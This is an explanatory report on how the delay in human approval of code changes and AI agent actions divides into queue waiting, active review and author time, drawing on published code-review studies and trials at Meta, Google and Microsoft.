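# Waiting for a reviewer and reviewing: the two parts of human approval delay

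## What an approval delay is made of

Approval delay is the time between a request for a person's approval and that person's decision. The request might concern an engineer's change to a program, an employee's access to a database, or the next command of an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, using software tools). The reviewer spends some of the delay reading and thinking. During the rest, the request waits in a queue or goes back to its author for repairs.

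Many of the measurements come from code review, in which programmers check one another's changes before adding them to the product, because code review tools log each step. *Pull requests*, a help page on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes into a project, which means adding them to the shared code. Meta's engineers call the same thing a diff. In other kinds of office work, the request is more often a ticket, an entry in a tracking system that passes from person to person until someone closes it.

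*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes how a review usually goes. The author prepares the change with a description, and one or more reviewers receive a notification. Each reviewer checks the code and comments, and they then accept the change, reject it or ask for rework. If they ask for rework, the author updates the code and another cycle, or review round, begins.

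### One request by the clock

In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer submits a pull request at 16:00 on a Tuesday. The reviewer, busy with other things, opens it at 10:00 on Wednesday, reads for 10 minutes and sends it back with comments. The engineer returns a revised version at 11:40. The reviewer opens that at 14:00, checks the revisions for 5 minutes and approves the change. The engineer merges it at 14:20.

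| Interval | Length | Part of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 16:00 to Wednesday 10:00 | 18 h | Queue waiting time |
| 10:00 to 10:10 | 10 min | Active review time |
| 10:10 to 11:40 | 1 h 30 min | Author time |
| 11:40 to 14:00 | 2 h 20 min | Queue waiting time |
| 14:00 to 14:05 | 5 min | Active review time |
| 14:05 to 14:20 | 15 min | None: the decision is already made |

Elapsed approval time runs from the request to the decision, which here is 22 hours and 5 minutes. Queue waiting time, when the request is ready but no reviewer is working on it, is 20 hours and 20 minutes (92% of the delay). Active review time, when a reviewer is reading, testing, commenting or deciding, is 15 minutes (1%). Author time, when the request is back with its author, is 90 minutes (7%). This includes any time the author was in a meeting and had not yet seen the comments.

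Meta's code review metrics could be used to separate waiting from reviewing. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) defines three: the total time from a diff's publication until it closes, the time it spends waiting for review or under review, and the time reviewers spend looking at it. Subtracting the third from the second gives the time spent waiting for a reviewer, and subtracting the second from the first gives the time spent with the author. The waiting time is exact only if reviewers don't overlap, because two people who read the same diff at once for 10 minutes add 20 minutes to the third metric but only 10 to the second.

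### Calendar hours and working hours

Sixteen of the hours spent waiting fell between 17:00 and 9:00, when neither engineer was at work. Counting or excluding these hours is a choice that changes the result a good deal. The comparison below applies a working day of 9:00 to 17:00 to the same case and to a version in which the author submits on a Friday and the reviewer opens the request on Monday.

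| | Calendar hours, Tuesday to Wednesday | Calendar hours, Friday to Monday | Working hours, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue waiting time | 20 h 20 min (92%) | 68 h 20 min (97.5%) | 4 h 20 min (71%) |
| Active review time | 15 min (1%) | 15 min (0.4%) | 15 min (4%) |
| Author time | 1 h 30 min (7%) | 1 h 30 min (2%) | 1 h 30 min (25%) |
| Elapsed approval time | 22 h 5 min | 70 h 5 min | 6 h 5 min |

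Waiting's share of working hours also depends much more on what the reviewer does than its share of calendar time. If the reviewer had opened the revision as soon as it arrived, waiting would still be 91% of the calendar time between Tuesday and Wednesday, but only 53% of the working time. Leaving author time out of the total raises waiting's share in the original case to 99% of calendar time and 95% of working time.

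Weekends matter in real data too. In *Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take*, Chen, Rigby and Nagappan (2022) built a model to predict how long a diff at Meta would spend in review. The day of the week was the strongest predictor, because diffs submitted near the weekend may have to wait for Monday. Once they removed weekend time, the remaining features, including diff size and the reviewers' number of meetings, predicted little. This is weak evidence that reading does not take up much of the time in review, since bigger diffs would probably take noticeably longer if it did.

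Published norms do not always make clear whether they count working hours or calendar hours. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's expectation of feedback "within 24 (working) hours", which on a literal reading is three eight-hour days. Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, quote a guideline from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, that reviewers respond within 24 hours, not counting weekends and holidays, which is one weekday. Working hours seem better for judging reviewers' habits, since reviewers are not expected to work at night. Calendar hours are better for measuring when a change reaches its users, or how much working time a delay takes from an AI agent that could have worked through the night.

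### What the records can show

Review tools commonly record when somebody submitted a change, commented on it and approved it. The gaps between those times give the elapsed time but don't separate waiting from reviewing. GitHub's data, for instance, includes when a reviewer submitted a review but not when they began reading the change.

Measuring the delay from a change's creation can also count the author's own work as waiting, because an author can post a draft before asking for a review. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) measures from the first review request because, in its Mozilla Firefox data, 5% of changes had eight hours or more between creation and that request.

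The closest measure of waiting time in ordinary logs is time to first response. Kudrjavets and colleagues define it as the time from the publication of a change to the first comment, acceptance or rejection by a human other than the author. In the Tuesday case it is 18 hours and 10 minutes, of which 18 hours were waiting, so it overstates the wait only slightly. But a first response after one hour could mean 5 minutes of waiting and 55 of reviewing, or the reverse. Kudrjavets and colleagues inspected a random sample of reviews in which the first response took longer than an eight-hour working day. Reviewers had explained the delay in only 2% of them, mostly by saying they were busy with something else. Kudrjavets and colleagues conclude that what happened before the response "is not tracked anywhere".

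Approximating active review time requires a log of what reviewers do on their screens. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes such a system at Google. It collects events such as button clicks from dozens of tools and joins them into sessions. Events go into one session if they fall on the same day, within 10 minutes of each other, and do not belong to different tasks. A session lasts from its first event to its last. This rule can undercount review time by leaving out 12 minutes of reading without a click, or overcount it by including an eight-minute coffee break.

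Jaspan and colleagues checked the results against one-day diaries kept by 25 engineers. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement was 0.81 for reviewing time, close to the 0.84 for email, which they treated as an easy case. Even so, logging when the review window gained or lost focus raised measured review activity by about two hours per engineer per week, so a log without these events can evidently miss a lot of reading.

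Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Developers’ Negative Feelings about Code Review*, used logs of this kind to total the time that Google's reviewers spent viewing, commenting on or working on each change, including time spent viewing documentation. The median was 4 minutes and the 90th percentile was 48. They also measured the active work of the change's author between the request and the merge, which had a median of 13 minutes and a 90th percentile of 112. This is less than author time as used above, because it excludes the time when comments are unread. Neither measure includes in-person conversations.

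### Medians, means and slow cases

Engineers often write percentiles as P50, P75 and so on, where P50 is the median. Percentiles are useful for delays because a few very slow cases pull the mean far above the median. If five requests wait 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 hours, the median is 3 hours and the mean is 20, which is far from any of the actual waits. Real logs have a similar gap. For Mozilla, Kudrjavets and colleagues report a median time to first response of about 5.5 hours and a mean of about 43.

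The median times for the phases of a pull request need not add up to the median total, because the request with the median wait may not be the one with the median total. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report on activity at GitHub, gives medians of 54 minutes to first review, 12 minutes from last review to merge, and 96 minutes overall. The two phases add up to only 66 minutes, even though most of these pull requests had a single reviewer and so no gap between first and last review. Dividing the median wait by the median total therefore does not give the share of time a typical request spends waiting. Finding that requires calculating the share for each request and then taking the median of those shares.

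### Two kinds of sign-off on AI agents

A person may have to approve an agent's finished work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, which covers the company's coding agent, tells the user to check the agent's pull request thoroughly before merging it. If the project requires approvals, the user's own does not count and another reviewer has to approve, so the work can wait for two people. By default, GitHub's automated workflows, which teams use to build and test code, also don't run on the agent's changes until somebody clicks a button to allow them.

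Since September 2026, an approval may come from AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that its AI reviewer can submit approvals that count towards the required number if administrators switch this on. Anyone measuring human approval delay from newer logs will have to separate the AI's approvals from people's.

The other kind of sign-off comes in the middle of a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its developer guide that this happens when Claude needs permission for an action, such as deleting files, or an answer to a question, such as which database to use for a new project. Execution then pauses until a response arrives, indefinitely if none does. An agent in this state is a blocked agent. A developer can have the process exit and resume later, which frees computing resources but doesn't make the response arrive any sooner.

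The same wait can delay work more when an agent needs permission partway through a task. After an agent finishes a pull request, its operator can start it on something else while the pull request waits for review. But if an agent stops mid-task at 16:00 to ask for permission and the operator answers at 10:00 the next day, the task ends 18 hours later than it could have, even though the answer may have taken ten seconds. As in code review, the time between the pause and the answer includes both the wait and the reading, so it doesn't show how long each took.

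### The claim that waiting is most of the delay

apenwarr (2026), in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, states the common view bluntly. The post, by the chief executive of the software company Tailscale, proposes that each layer of approval multiplies the time a job takes by ten, and that "almost all the extra time is spent sitting and waiting". A bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes 5 hours once a colleague has to review it. Approval of a design document by a team of architects makes it 50 hours, and getting onto another team's calendar makes it 500, or twelve weeks.

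This is a rule of thumb, and apenwarr gives no measurements for it. The post describes its figures as wall-clock time, but it equates 500 hours with twelve weeks, which is right only at about 40 hours a week. On the calendar, 500 hours is about three weeks. So the figures are in working hours, and a high share of waiting is harder to reach when only working hours count.

Reading can also take a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. That much reading probably lengthens the queue too, since requests tend to wait longer when reviewers are busier. But the finding does not show how much of any one request's delay is reading.

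To find out, one needs to know when each request became ready, when a reviewer started and stopped working on it, and when it went back to the author and returned. If Q is queue waiting time, R is active review time on the clock and A is author time, the share of waiting is

w = Q / (Q + R + A)

The claim is right about a request only if w is above one half, meaning the request waits for longer than reviewing and revising take together. A short reading time isn't enough to show this. If a request takes 24 hours and the reviewer reads for 4 minutes, the other 99.7% of the delay includes both time in the queue and time with the author, and the author may have had the request for most of it. If a dataset has only elapsed time and reading time, 1 − R/(Q + R + A) is an upper limit on the waiting share.

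Waiting's share of the delay also depends on whether it is measured across all hours of delay or for a typical request. Suppose three requests each take 15 minutes to review, and none goes back to its author. Two wait 5 minutes for a reviewer, and the third waits 40 hours. Waiting is then 98% of the total delay, but only 25% of the delay for the median request.

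## Meta: cutting the wait while watching reading time

Meta records how long a diff spends in review and how long reviewers spend looking at it. Since 2021 its code review team has tried to shorten the time in review without reducing the time spent looking, and has tested most of its ideas in randomised trials. Because the trials track both times, the team can tell a shorter wait from a hastier review, which is impossible with the timestamps in an ordinary review log.

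### Time In Review and Eyeball Time

In a 2022 post on its engineering blog, Meta defines Time In Review as the total time a diff spends waiting for a reviewer to act, across all its review rounds. The time a reviewer spends reading the diff counts, so Time In Review is queue waiting time plus active review time, excluding author time.

Eyeball Time is the total time reviewers spend looking at a diff. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2025) call it TimeSpent in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* and measure it as time on the diff's page in the review tool, which presumably excludes any testing a reviewer does elsewhere.

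In the invented Tuesday case, Time In Review is 20 hours and 35 minutes, and the 15 minutes of Eyeball Time are 1.2% of it. Dividing Eyeball Time by Time In Review would also give a good estimate for real diffs, though Eyeball Time can include time spent looking at a diff while its author is still revising it.

But Meta's post gives no value for Eyeball Time. Three later papers from the company use the metric: *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, the 2026 paper *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, and the paper by Rigby and colleagues. All three report percentage changes in Eyeball Time but no absolute times. None of these publications gives the ratio of Eyeball Time to Time In Review, although Meta evidently has the data to calculate it.

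### The slowest quarter of reviews

In early 2021, the team found that the median diff spent only a few hours in review, but the 75th percentile was as much as a day. *AI-Assisted Fixes* reports similar figures, with a median of 2.5 hours and about 75% of reviews finished within 24 hours.

The team compared these times with a company survey. According to DX, which publishes a newsletter on developer productivity, the survey asked engineers how satisfied they were with how long their diffs took to get reviewed. *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports that 84.7% were satisfied. Satisfaction was closely correlated with each engineer's own P75. Engineers whose slowest quarter of diffs took longer were less satisfied. Those engineers may also differ in other ways, such as by working on code that few colleagues understand, so the correlation doesn't establish that slow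 reviews made them less satisfied. The team still made P75 Time In Review its main target because of this correlation.

Chen and colleagues report from a developer survey that reviews start to feel slow after about 24 hours. This is probably not a sharp threshold, because DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a summary of the nudge study, describes dissatisfaction rising with P75 without a sudden jump.

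Even without a figure for Eyeball Time, we can infer that these slow reviews are mostly waiting, at least in calendar hours. A diff that spends 24 hours in a single review round has to wait overnight. If it arrives at 9:00 one day and gets its decision at 17:00 the next, the round takes 32 hours. A reviewer with an eight-hour working day would have to spend both days doing nothing but reading the diff to reduce waiting to half of that time. The argument doesn't hold if we count only working hours, or for faster diffs, which can arrive and get approval in the same afternoon.

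Chen and colleagues built their prediction model partly to find the best moment to remind reviewers, but it failed at this because nothing apart from weekends predicted much. They therefore recommended reminding reviewers once a diff has waited a fixed length of time. They also suggested sending reminders near the start of the working day, and sooner on Fridays so that diffs wouldn't wait through the weekend.

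### Why the team watched reading time

If reviewers approve diffs without reading them properly, which engineers call rubber-stamping, Time In Review falls and the team appears to have succeeded even though reviews have become worse. Eyeball Time should also fall in that case, so Meta's team made it a guardrail metric, meaning one that a new feature must not harm while improving something else.

The check is coarse because time on a page doesn't measure whether the reviewer found the bugs. Eyeball Time is also a total across reviewers, so it could hold steady if an extra person joined the review while everyone read less carefully. A trial can also miss a small fall in reading time. Even so, if time in review drops a good deal and reading time doesn't, careless approval probably isn't the reason.

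### Reminding reviewers about stale diffs

Meta built NudgeBot, after Microsoft had tried something similar, to follow up on diffs that nobody has acted on for 24 hours. It estimates which reviewer is most likely to respond and sends them a chat message with context and buttons for quick actions, including one to be reminded later. According to DX, the most useful predictors of a response are the time the reviewer had previously spent on the author's diffs, how the reviewer was assigned, and the number of reviewers on the diff.

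After a trial with 15 volunteer teams, Meta ran a 28-day experiment with about 15,000 engineers in the test group and 16,000 in the control group. It randomised clusters of engineers who often reviewed one another's diffs. If it had randomised individuals, many reviews would have involved people from both groups, and the nudges could have affected the control group.

Average Time In Review fell by 6.8% (rounded to 7% in Meta's post), and the average time to a reviewer's first action fell by 9.9%. The share of diffs that took more than three days, not counting weekends, fell by 12%. The 12% is a relative change, so a share of 5% would fall to 4.4%.

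The fall in Time In Review was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). If nudges had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in 20. The evidence is stronger for first actions (p = 0.010) and for the slowest diffs (p = 0.004), which are also where a reminder should help most.

Eyeball Time did not change significantly. Neither did the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours, which the team watched as a second guardrail. This was sensible because reviewers who turn to old diffs might leave new ones waiting.

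### Naming one person

In psychology, the bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to act, or slower to do so, when a group shares responsibility. It can arise in code review when an author asks a whole team for a review, because each member may assume that a colleague will do it. Meta keeps most of its code in one shared repository, so engineers often change code that belongs to other teams. They may not know who on the other team should review the change, which is a good reason to ask the whole team.

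In spring 2023, Rigby and colleagues tested a remedy on 12,500 authors. When an author in the test group had assigned only a team, the system also assigned one person, picked at random from the three most highly recommended reviewers. Time In Review fell by 11.6%, and the time reviewers spent looking at each diff did not change significantly.

One engineer objected that this would take reviewers' time away from other diffs. Rigby and colleagues checked diffs that already had an individual reviewer and found no significant change in their time in review. The trial therefore seems to have removed some waiting rather than just moving it to other diffs. Meta now assigns an individual reviewer to every diff that would otherwise be assigned only to a team.

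### Changes with little or no measured effect on the wait

The team's other ideas did less for Time In Review, or Meta did not report their effect on it. Next Reviewable Diff copies the way video streaming services start the next episode, offering a reviewer who finishes a diff another that they are likely to want to review. After its launch, daily review actions, such as comments and approvals, rose by 17% overall. Engineers who used the feature performed 44% more actions than the average reviewer, but keen reviewers may have been more likely to use it. Meta's post doesn't report the feature's effect on Time In Review, and more actions don't necessarily mean shorter waits, since some could be additional comments on diffs that someone was already reviewing.

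Meta also rebuilt the system that recommends reviewers to authors. The old version relied heavily on who had last edited the code, and often suggested people who had moved to other projects. In a trial on 82,000 diffs in spring 2022, one of the new system's top three suggestions took part in the review 73% of the time, up from 59%. The new system delivered 90% of its suggestions within 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds before, and authors clicked on them 27% more often. Yet Rigby and colleagues found no significant change in Time In Review.

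Meta's post does credit the new recommender with a 1.5% increase in diffs reviewed within 24 hours. Both results can be true, since a few more diffs could be reviewed within 24 hours without much effect on the average. The gain is small compared with the gain from naming one person. Authors often know who should review their code, so a better list may save them some typing without getting the reviewer to start any sooner.

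In winter 2023, Rigby and colleagues tested a third version of the recommender on 28,000 authors. It favoured reviewers who had spent less time reviewing in the past week. Microsoft had reported 14% to 21% shorter reviews from a similar system, but Meta found no significant change. The top suggested reviewer's workload fell by about 18%, much less than the 73% the team had calculated from past data. When the least busy candidate didn't know the code, authors picked someone further down the list. The trial didn't spread reviews much more evenly, so it is a poor test of whether doing so would shorten the wait.

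### What the trials imply about waiting

Four of these experiments measured both Time In Review and reading time.

| Change | Size of trial | Time In Review | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders after 24 hours without action | About 31,000 engineers | −6.8% (p = 0.049) | No significant change |
| One named reviewer added to a team request | 12,500 authors | −11.6% (p < 0.01) | No significant change (p = 0.37) |
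| More accurate recommendations | 82,000 diffs | No significant change (p = 0.33) | No significant change (p = 0.58) |
| Recommendations adjusted for workload | 28,000 authors | No significant change (p = 0.75) | No significant change (p = 0.85) |

The first two results show that some of the delay was avoidable waiting, and they put a lower limit on the total share spent waiting. If reading time stayed the same while Time In Review fell by 11.6%, the whole reduction came from the wait, so waiting was at least 11.6% of Time In Review for diffs with only a team assigned. The same reasoning gives at least 6.8% for the diffs in the nudge trial. Both limits are approximate because the trials measured the changes with some error.

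Neither limit is close to one half, so the trials don't establish that waiting is most of the delay. Suppose diffs averaged 10 hours in review before the team started naming a reviewer. A fall of 11.6% would save about 70 minutes. That could happen if the diff waited for 9 hours and 50 minutes and reviewers read for 10 minutes, or if it waited for 2 hours and they read for 8. The first case is much more plausible because the median reading time in Google's logs was 4 minutes, but that evidence comes from another company and not from the trials.

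### When reviewers have more to look at

In late 2024, Meta ran a trial of a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a code change to address it. The tool was meant to save authors work, but reviewers saw the proposals too and felt they had to check them. *AI-Assisted Fixes* reports that the time reviewers spent looking at diffs rose by 6.7% and Time In Review by 5.5%. When the team collapsed the proposals on the reviewer's screen, so that only authors saw them by default, a second trial found no significant increase in either measure.

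These two percentages are a poor basis for estimating reading's share of Time In Review. If waits stayed the same, a 6.7% increase in reading would raise the total by 6.7% times that share. Reading would have to be 82% of Time In Review to produce a 5.5% rise, which is hard to believe when a typical diff spends hours in review.

The waits probably grew too. Reviewers may have put off diffs that had become more work, or longer reviews may have kept the next diffs waiting. The estimate is also imprecise. The true rise in Time In Review could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 10.4%, judging by the reported p-value of 0.029. At the low end, reading's share would be only about 8%, even if the waits hadn't changed.

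Paraspatki and colleagues deliberately increased scrutiny of the 5% of diffs that a model rated most likely to cause an incident. Meta's system assigned an extra reviewer to each of these diffs and warned authors who tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another suitable one. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason. In a five-week trial on 15,794 diffs, reviewers wrote 6% more comments and authors abandoned 13% more diffs. Eyeball Time rose by 0.97%, while the time from publication to merging rose by only 0.45%.

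A second trial, on 5,372 diffs, compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer. The newer method, which gave more weight to recent experience with the code and the author, raised Eyeball Time by 10.8% without significantly changing the time from publication to merging. This is weak evidence that reading is a small part of the whole delay, because Paraspatki and colleagues do not report how large an increase in the time to merging the trial could have missed.

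### More code to review

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The amount of code in each diff that a person merged roughly doubled. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, though they don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review. Part of the decline may be due to longer diffs taking longer to read, rather than to longer waits for a reviewer.

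The company responded by taking people out of some reviews. A system called RADAR assesses diffs using fixed rules, a machine-learned risk score and a language model's assessment of the code. Diffs that pass can go into the codebase without prior human approval, and riskier ones go to human reviewers as usual. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 diffs, and about 331,000 of them had gone into the codebase.

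Adams and colleagues found that the median time waiting for review or under review was 35% lower for diffs that RADAR handled than for those that people reviewed. They also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publication to closing, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring it to zero. In *what are code reviews even for*, DX interprets this as 3.3 times as fast, or roughly 70% less time.

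These comparisons are not from a randomised trial. RADAR selects low-risk diffs, which human reviewers might also have handled faster than average. The 35% does not mean that waiting for people made up 35% of the delay. If diffs had waited only for a human reviewer, removing that reviewer should have cut the time to almost nothing. Adams and colleagues do not break down the remaining time, which could include automated checks and diffs that RADAR passed on to people.

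## Google and Microsoft: hours of review inside longer delays

Meta has published percentage changes in reading time, but not the times themselves. Google has published reading times in minutes and elapsed times, but for different sets of changes. The research on Microsoft covers elapsed times, developers' complaints and a large trial of reminders, but not logged reading time. The figures for Google and Microsoft don't show what share of any one request's delay was spent waiting, but they do narrow the possible range.

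Nearly all of the data in this section predate coding agents, and reviewers seem to divide their time differently when AI has written the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 survey respondents ranked the activities that take up their review time, and running the code ranked higher for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. The review times below are therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to review an agent's work today.

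### Google's review logs

Google requires a review of every change to its main codebase. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed logs of about 9 million changes from January 2014 to July 2016, involving more than 25,000 authors and reviewers. It excluded changes that nobody reviewed, changes by automated processes, and changes not yet in the codebase. The last exclusion removes abandoned changes, which may well have been slow.

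The whole review process took a median of under 4 hours. The median wait for first feedback was less than an hour for small changes and about 5 hours for very large ones. On weekdays, 70% of changes went into the codebase within 24 hours of being sent out.

Sadowski and colleagues don't define "small" or "very large". Egelman and colleagues list Google's size labels, which run from under 10 lines to over 1,000. In a three-month sample, 62% of changes had fewer than 50 lines and only 3% had more than 1,000. If the five-hour figure is based on the same labels, it applies to few changes.

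Large changes may get slower feedback because they take longer to read, or because reviewers put them off until they have a free hour. The published medians fit either explanation. Unlike Meta's slowest reviews, a typical review at Google can finish without running overnight, so we need to know how long reviewers spend actively reviewing to estimate how much of the delay is waiting.

### Minutes per review

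Sadowski and colleagues measured active reviewing time over five weeks starting in October 2016. They used a 10-minute rule, like the one Jaspan and colleagues describe, to group logged events into sessions, then added up the sessions' lengths. Developers spent a median of 2.6 hours and a mean of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

In the main dataset, the median developer reviewed 4 changes a week. Dividing the median weekly review time of 2.6 hours by 4 gives 39 minutes per review, or 16% of a four-hour latency. This estimate assumes that the developer with the median hours also did the median number of reviews, that habits in late 2016 matched those of the previous two and a half years, and that each change had one reviewer (fewer than 25% had more).

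The 39-minute estimate also assumes that those 4 reviews took up all of the 2.6 hours, which is probably wrong. The hours include time spent on changes that the reviewer only commented on or that the author later abandoned, but the count includes only changes that the reviewer approved and that went into the codebase. Correcting for this would lower the estimate.

The estimate is compatible with the 4-minute median that Egelman and colleagues measured, because dividing total hours by the number of reviews gives something close to a mean. If review times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for durations with a long tail, their median and their 90th percentile of 48 minutes imply a mean of about 26 minutes. The average review time at Google was therefore probably closer to half an hour than to 4 minutes.

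### The author's working time

The rest of the delay includes both queue waiting and the time authors spend responding to comments and revising their changes, which Google's researchers call "shepherding". The median shepherding time in Egelman and colleagues' logs was 13 minutes, but later publications from Google give a figure of about 60 minutes.

Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023), in *Resolving code review comments with ML*, call the 60 minutes an average. Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning*, call it an average in one place and a median in another. An average is more plausible, because a median of 60 would be hard to reconcile with a median of 13, and the log-normal calculation gives a mean of about 53.

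| Active time per change at Google | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 4 min | 48 min | About 26 min (log-normal estimate) or 39 min (weekly hours divided by reviews) |
| Author, between request and merge | 13 min | 112 min | About 53 min (log-normal estimate) or 60 min (published) |

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) uses "shepherding" more broadly, to cover the time of both authors and reviewers, starting with the initial coding. It describes shepherding as the part of review that takes the most time at Google, and reports that code review takes thousands of developer-years per year. That fits the earlier logs, since 3.2 hours is 8% of a 40-hour week. For 25,000 developers, this comes to 2,000 developer-years a year for reviewing alone.

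Using the higher means, reviewers work for 39 minutes and the author for 60. The total of 99 minutes is 41% of the four-hour median delay, which leaves more than half of the delay with nobody working on the change. This probably understates the waiting, because it compares mean working times with a median delay, and the mean delay is probably longer. Frömmgen and colleagues also found that authors sometimes edit a change while the reviewer is still reading it, so some of the 99 minutes may overlap.

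The data don't show how much of that idle time was queue waiting time and how much was author time.

Code authors seem to mind repeated rounds of review more than long reviewing times. Egelman and colleagues counted how often the author or reviewer sent a batch of comments. Changes with at least nine batches and more than 48 minutes of reviewing had 21 times the usual odds of frustrating their authors. Changes with long reviewing and shepherding times but fewer batches were not significantly more likely to cause any of the negative feelings in the survey. Egelman and colleagues suggest that reviewers of those changes may have been clearer at the start about what they wanted. Another possible reason is that each additional round brings another wait.

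### Reviewing that logs miss

Google's system assigns minutes to a change by looking for identifiers such as the review's number or the workspace where someone is editing the code. This lets it include work in other tools, but not in-person conversations.

Such conversations can be long. *Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (Greiler, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a study at Microsoft in which researchers sat with four teams for about a week each and interviewed 18 developers. They watched one reviewer and an author debug a change together for more than 90 minutes. In a follow-up survey, 44% of respondents preferred talking face to face when they needed a fast response, 38% preferred instant messages, and only 7% preferred the review tool. An hour that looks idle in a log may therefore include a good deal of reviewing.

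### Slower approvals at Microsoft

In 2013, Peter Rigby and Christian Bird compared code review at several companies and open-source projects. Sadowski and colleagues quote median times to approval from that comparison of 14.7, 18.9 and 19.8 hours for three Microsoft projects, 17.5 hours for a project at the chipmaker AMD, and 15.7 hours for Google's Chrome OS. They also cite a median of 24 hours at Microsoft from a later study.

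These are elapsed times, apparently in calendar hours. If an author and reviewer both work from 9:00 to 17:00 in the same place, a review that takes 19.8 hours includes a 16-hour night and 3.8 working hours. The night counts as queue waiting time if the reviewer had the request at 17:00, but as author time if the reviewer had sent it back for changes.

Sadowski and colleagues attribute Google's faster reviews to its culture of quick responses, its small changes and its use of one reviewer where most other projects had two. Extra reviewing time at Microsoft is unlikely to explain much of the difference. According to *ReviewRanker* (2023), which cites earlier research, Microsoft developers spent an average of four hours a week on code review. That is only 25% more than the mean at Google, but approvals at Microsoft took roughly four or five times as long. The comparison is rough because the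 number of reviews per developer may also have differed.

Some published review hours may include waiting. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that developers at another company spent between 5.2 and 10 hours a week on review, and compares this with Google's 3.2. The higher figures come from how long issues stayed in the "code review" state in project management software, which can include time when nobody was reviewing them.

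The March 2015 Microsoft survey went to 4,300 developers, and 911 replied. Respondents ranked getting feedback in time as their greatest challenge, followed by the size of reviews, time constraints and understanding the purpose of the code. One interviewee described reminding reviewers after about a day and knocking on their office door half a day later. Reviewers had trouble finding time for all the requests they received. One had just received a change that took "at least an hour to even look over".

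The ranking reflects what bothered developers and doesn't measure how many hours each problem took. Still, two of the top four challenges concern the code itself, which shows that reading was a burden apart from waiting. Waiting can also make reading harder. Greiler and colleagues note that when strict approval rules cause long delays, developers may bundle several changes into one larger, less coherent request.

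### How Microsoft's Nudge chooses whom to remind

Nudge, a forerunner of Meta's reminder bot, follows up on pull requests that have stayed open longer than expected. In *Nudge*, Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 22,875 completed pull requests from ten repositories to predict the time from a pull request's creation to its closing. They excluded weekend hours and any pull request that took less than a day or more than two weeks.

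The strongest predictors were the day of the week and how long the author's previous pull requests had taken, but their correlations with the total time were only about 0.16, and the number of lines changed had a correlation of 0.03. The model's predictions were off by an average of 32.6 hours, compared with 36.4 hours for guessing the mean every time. As at Meta, what is known about a change at the start is not much help in predicting its delay.

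Once a pull request has been open longer than predicted, Nudge checks for comments, new code or a change of status in the past 24 hours. If it finds none, it identifies who is holding up the pull request and posts a comment that mentions that person, who also gets an email. If both the author and a reviewer have something to do, Nudge reminds the author. It sends at most one reminder per pull request.

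To design this step, Maddila and colleagues examined 200 pull requests that had been open for at least 14 days.

| What had to happen next | Person responsible, according to the researchers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start the review | Reviewer | 51 |
| Check the author's revisions | Reviewer | 19 |
| Address the reviewer's comments | Author | 34 |
| Discuss the change further | Author | 47 |
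| Merge the approved change | Author | 49 |

Of the 200, 70 (35%) were waiting for a reviewer. Leaving out the 49 that already had approval raises the share to 46%. The share also depends on who was holding up the 47 that needed more discussion, in which the author had responded but the reviewer was not satisfied. If reviewers were holding up all of those, their share of the remaining 151 would be 77%.

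The sample also shows only who had to act on the day of the count, not who had held up the pull request during the previous two weeks. But the sample is still a good reason not to assume that a very old request has spent most of its time waiting for a reviewer.

### The 60% reduction

Maddila and colleagues tested Nudge for nine months in 147 repositories. They randomly assigned overdue pull requests to get no reminder, a reminder from a basic version, or one from the full version. The basic version used only the predicted time, without checking for recent activity or working out who was responsible.

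| Group | Pull requests | Average time from creation to closing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3,856 | 197.2 h | n/a |
| Basic version | 4,117 | 112.6 h | 43% |
| Full version | 4,383 | 77.7 h | 61% |

The reduction of about 60% applies only to the 4,383 pull requests in the full version's group. The paper's abstract gives the 60% figure for 8,500 pull requests, which is the total for both versions. Across all 8,500, the average was 94.6 hours, a reduction of 52%.

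Nudge's 60% result comes from a comparison with overdue pull requests, so it doesn't apply to reviews in general. This is one reason the effect is so much larger than the 6.8% in Meta's trial, which covered all diffs, including the many that never needed a reminder. The time to closing also includes the time from approval to merging, and abandoned pull requests count as closed.

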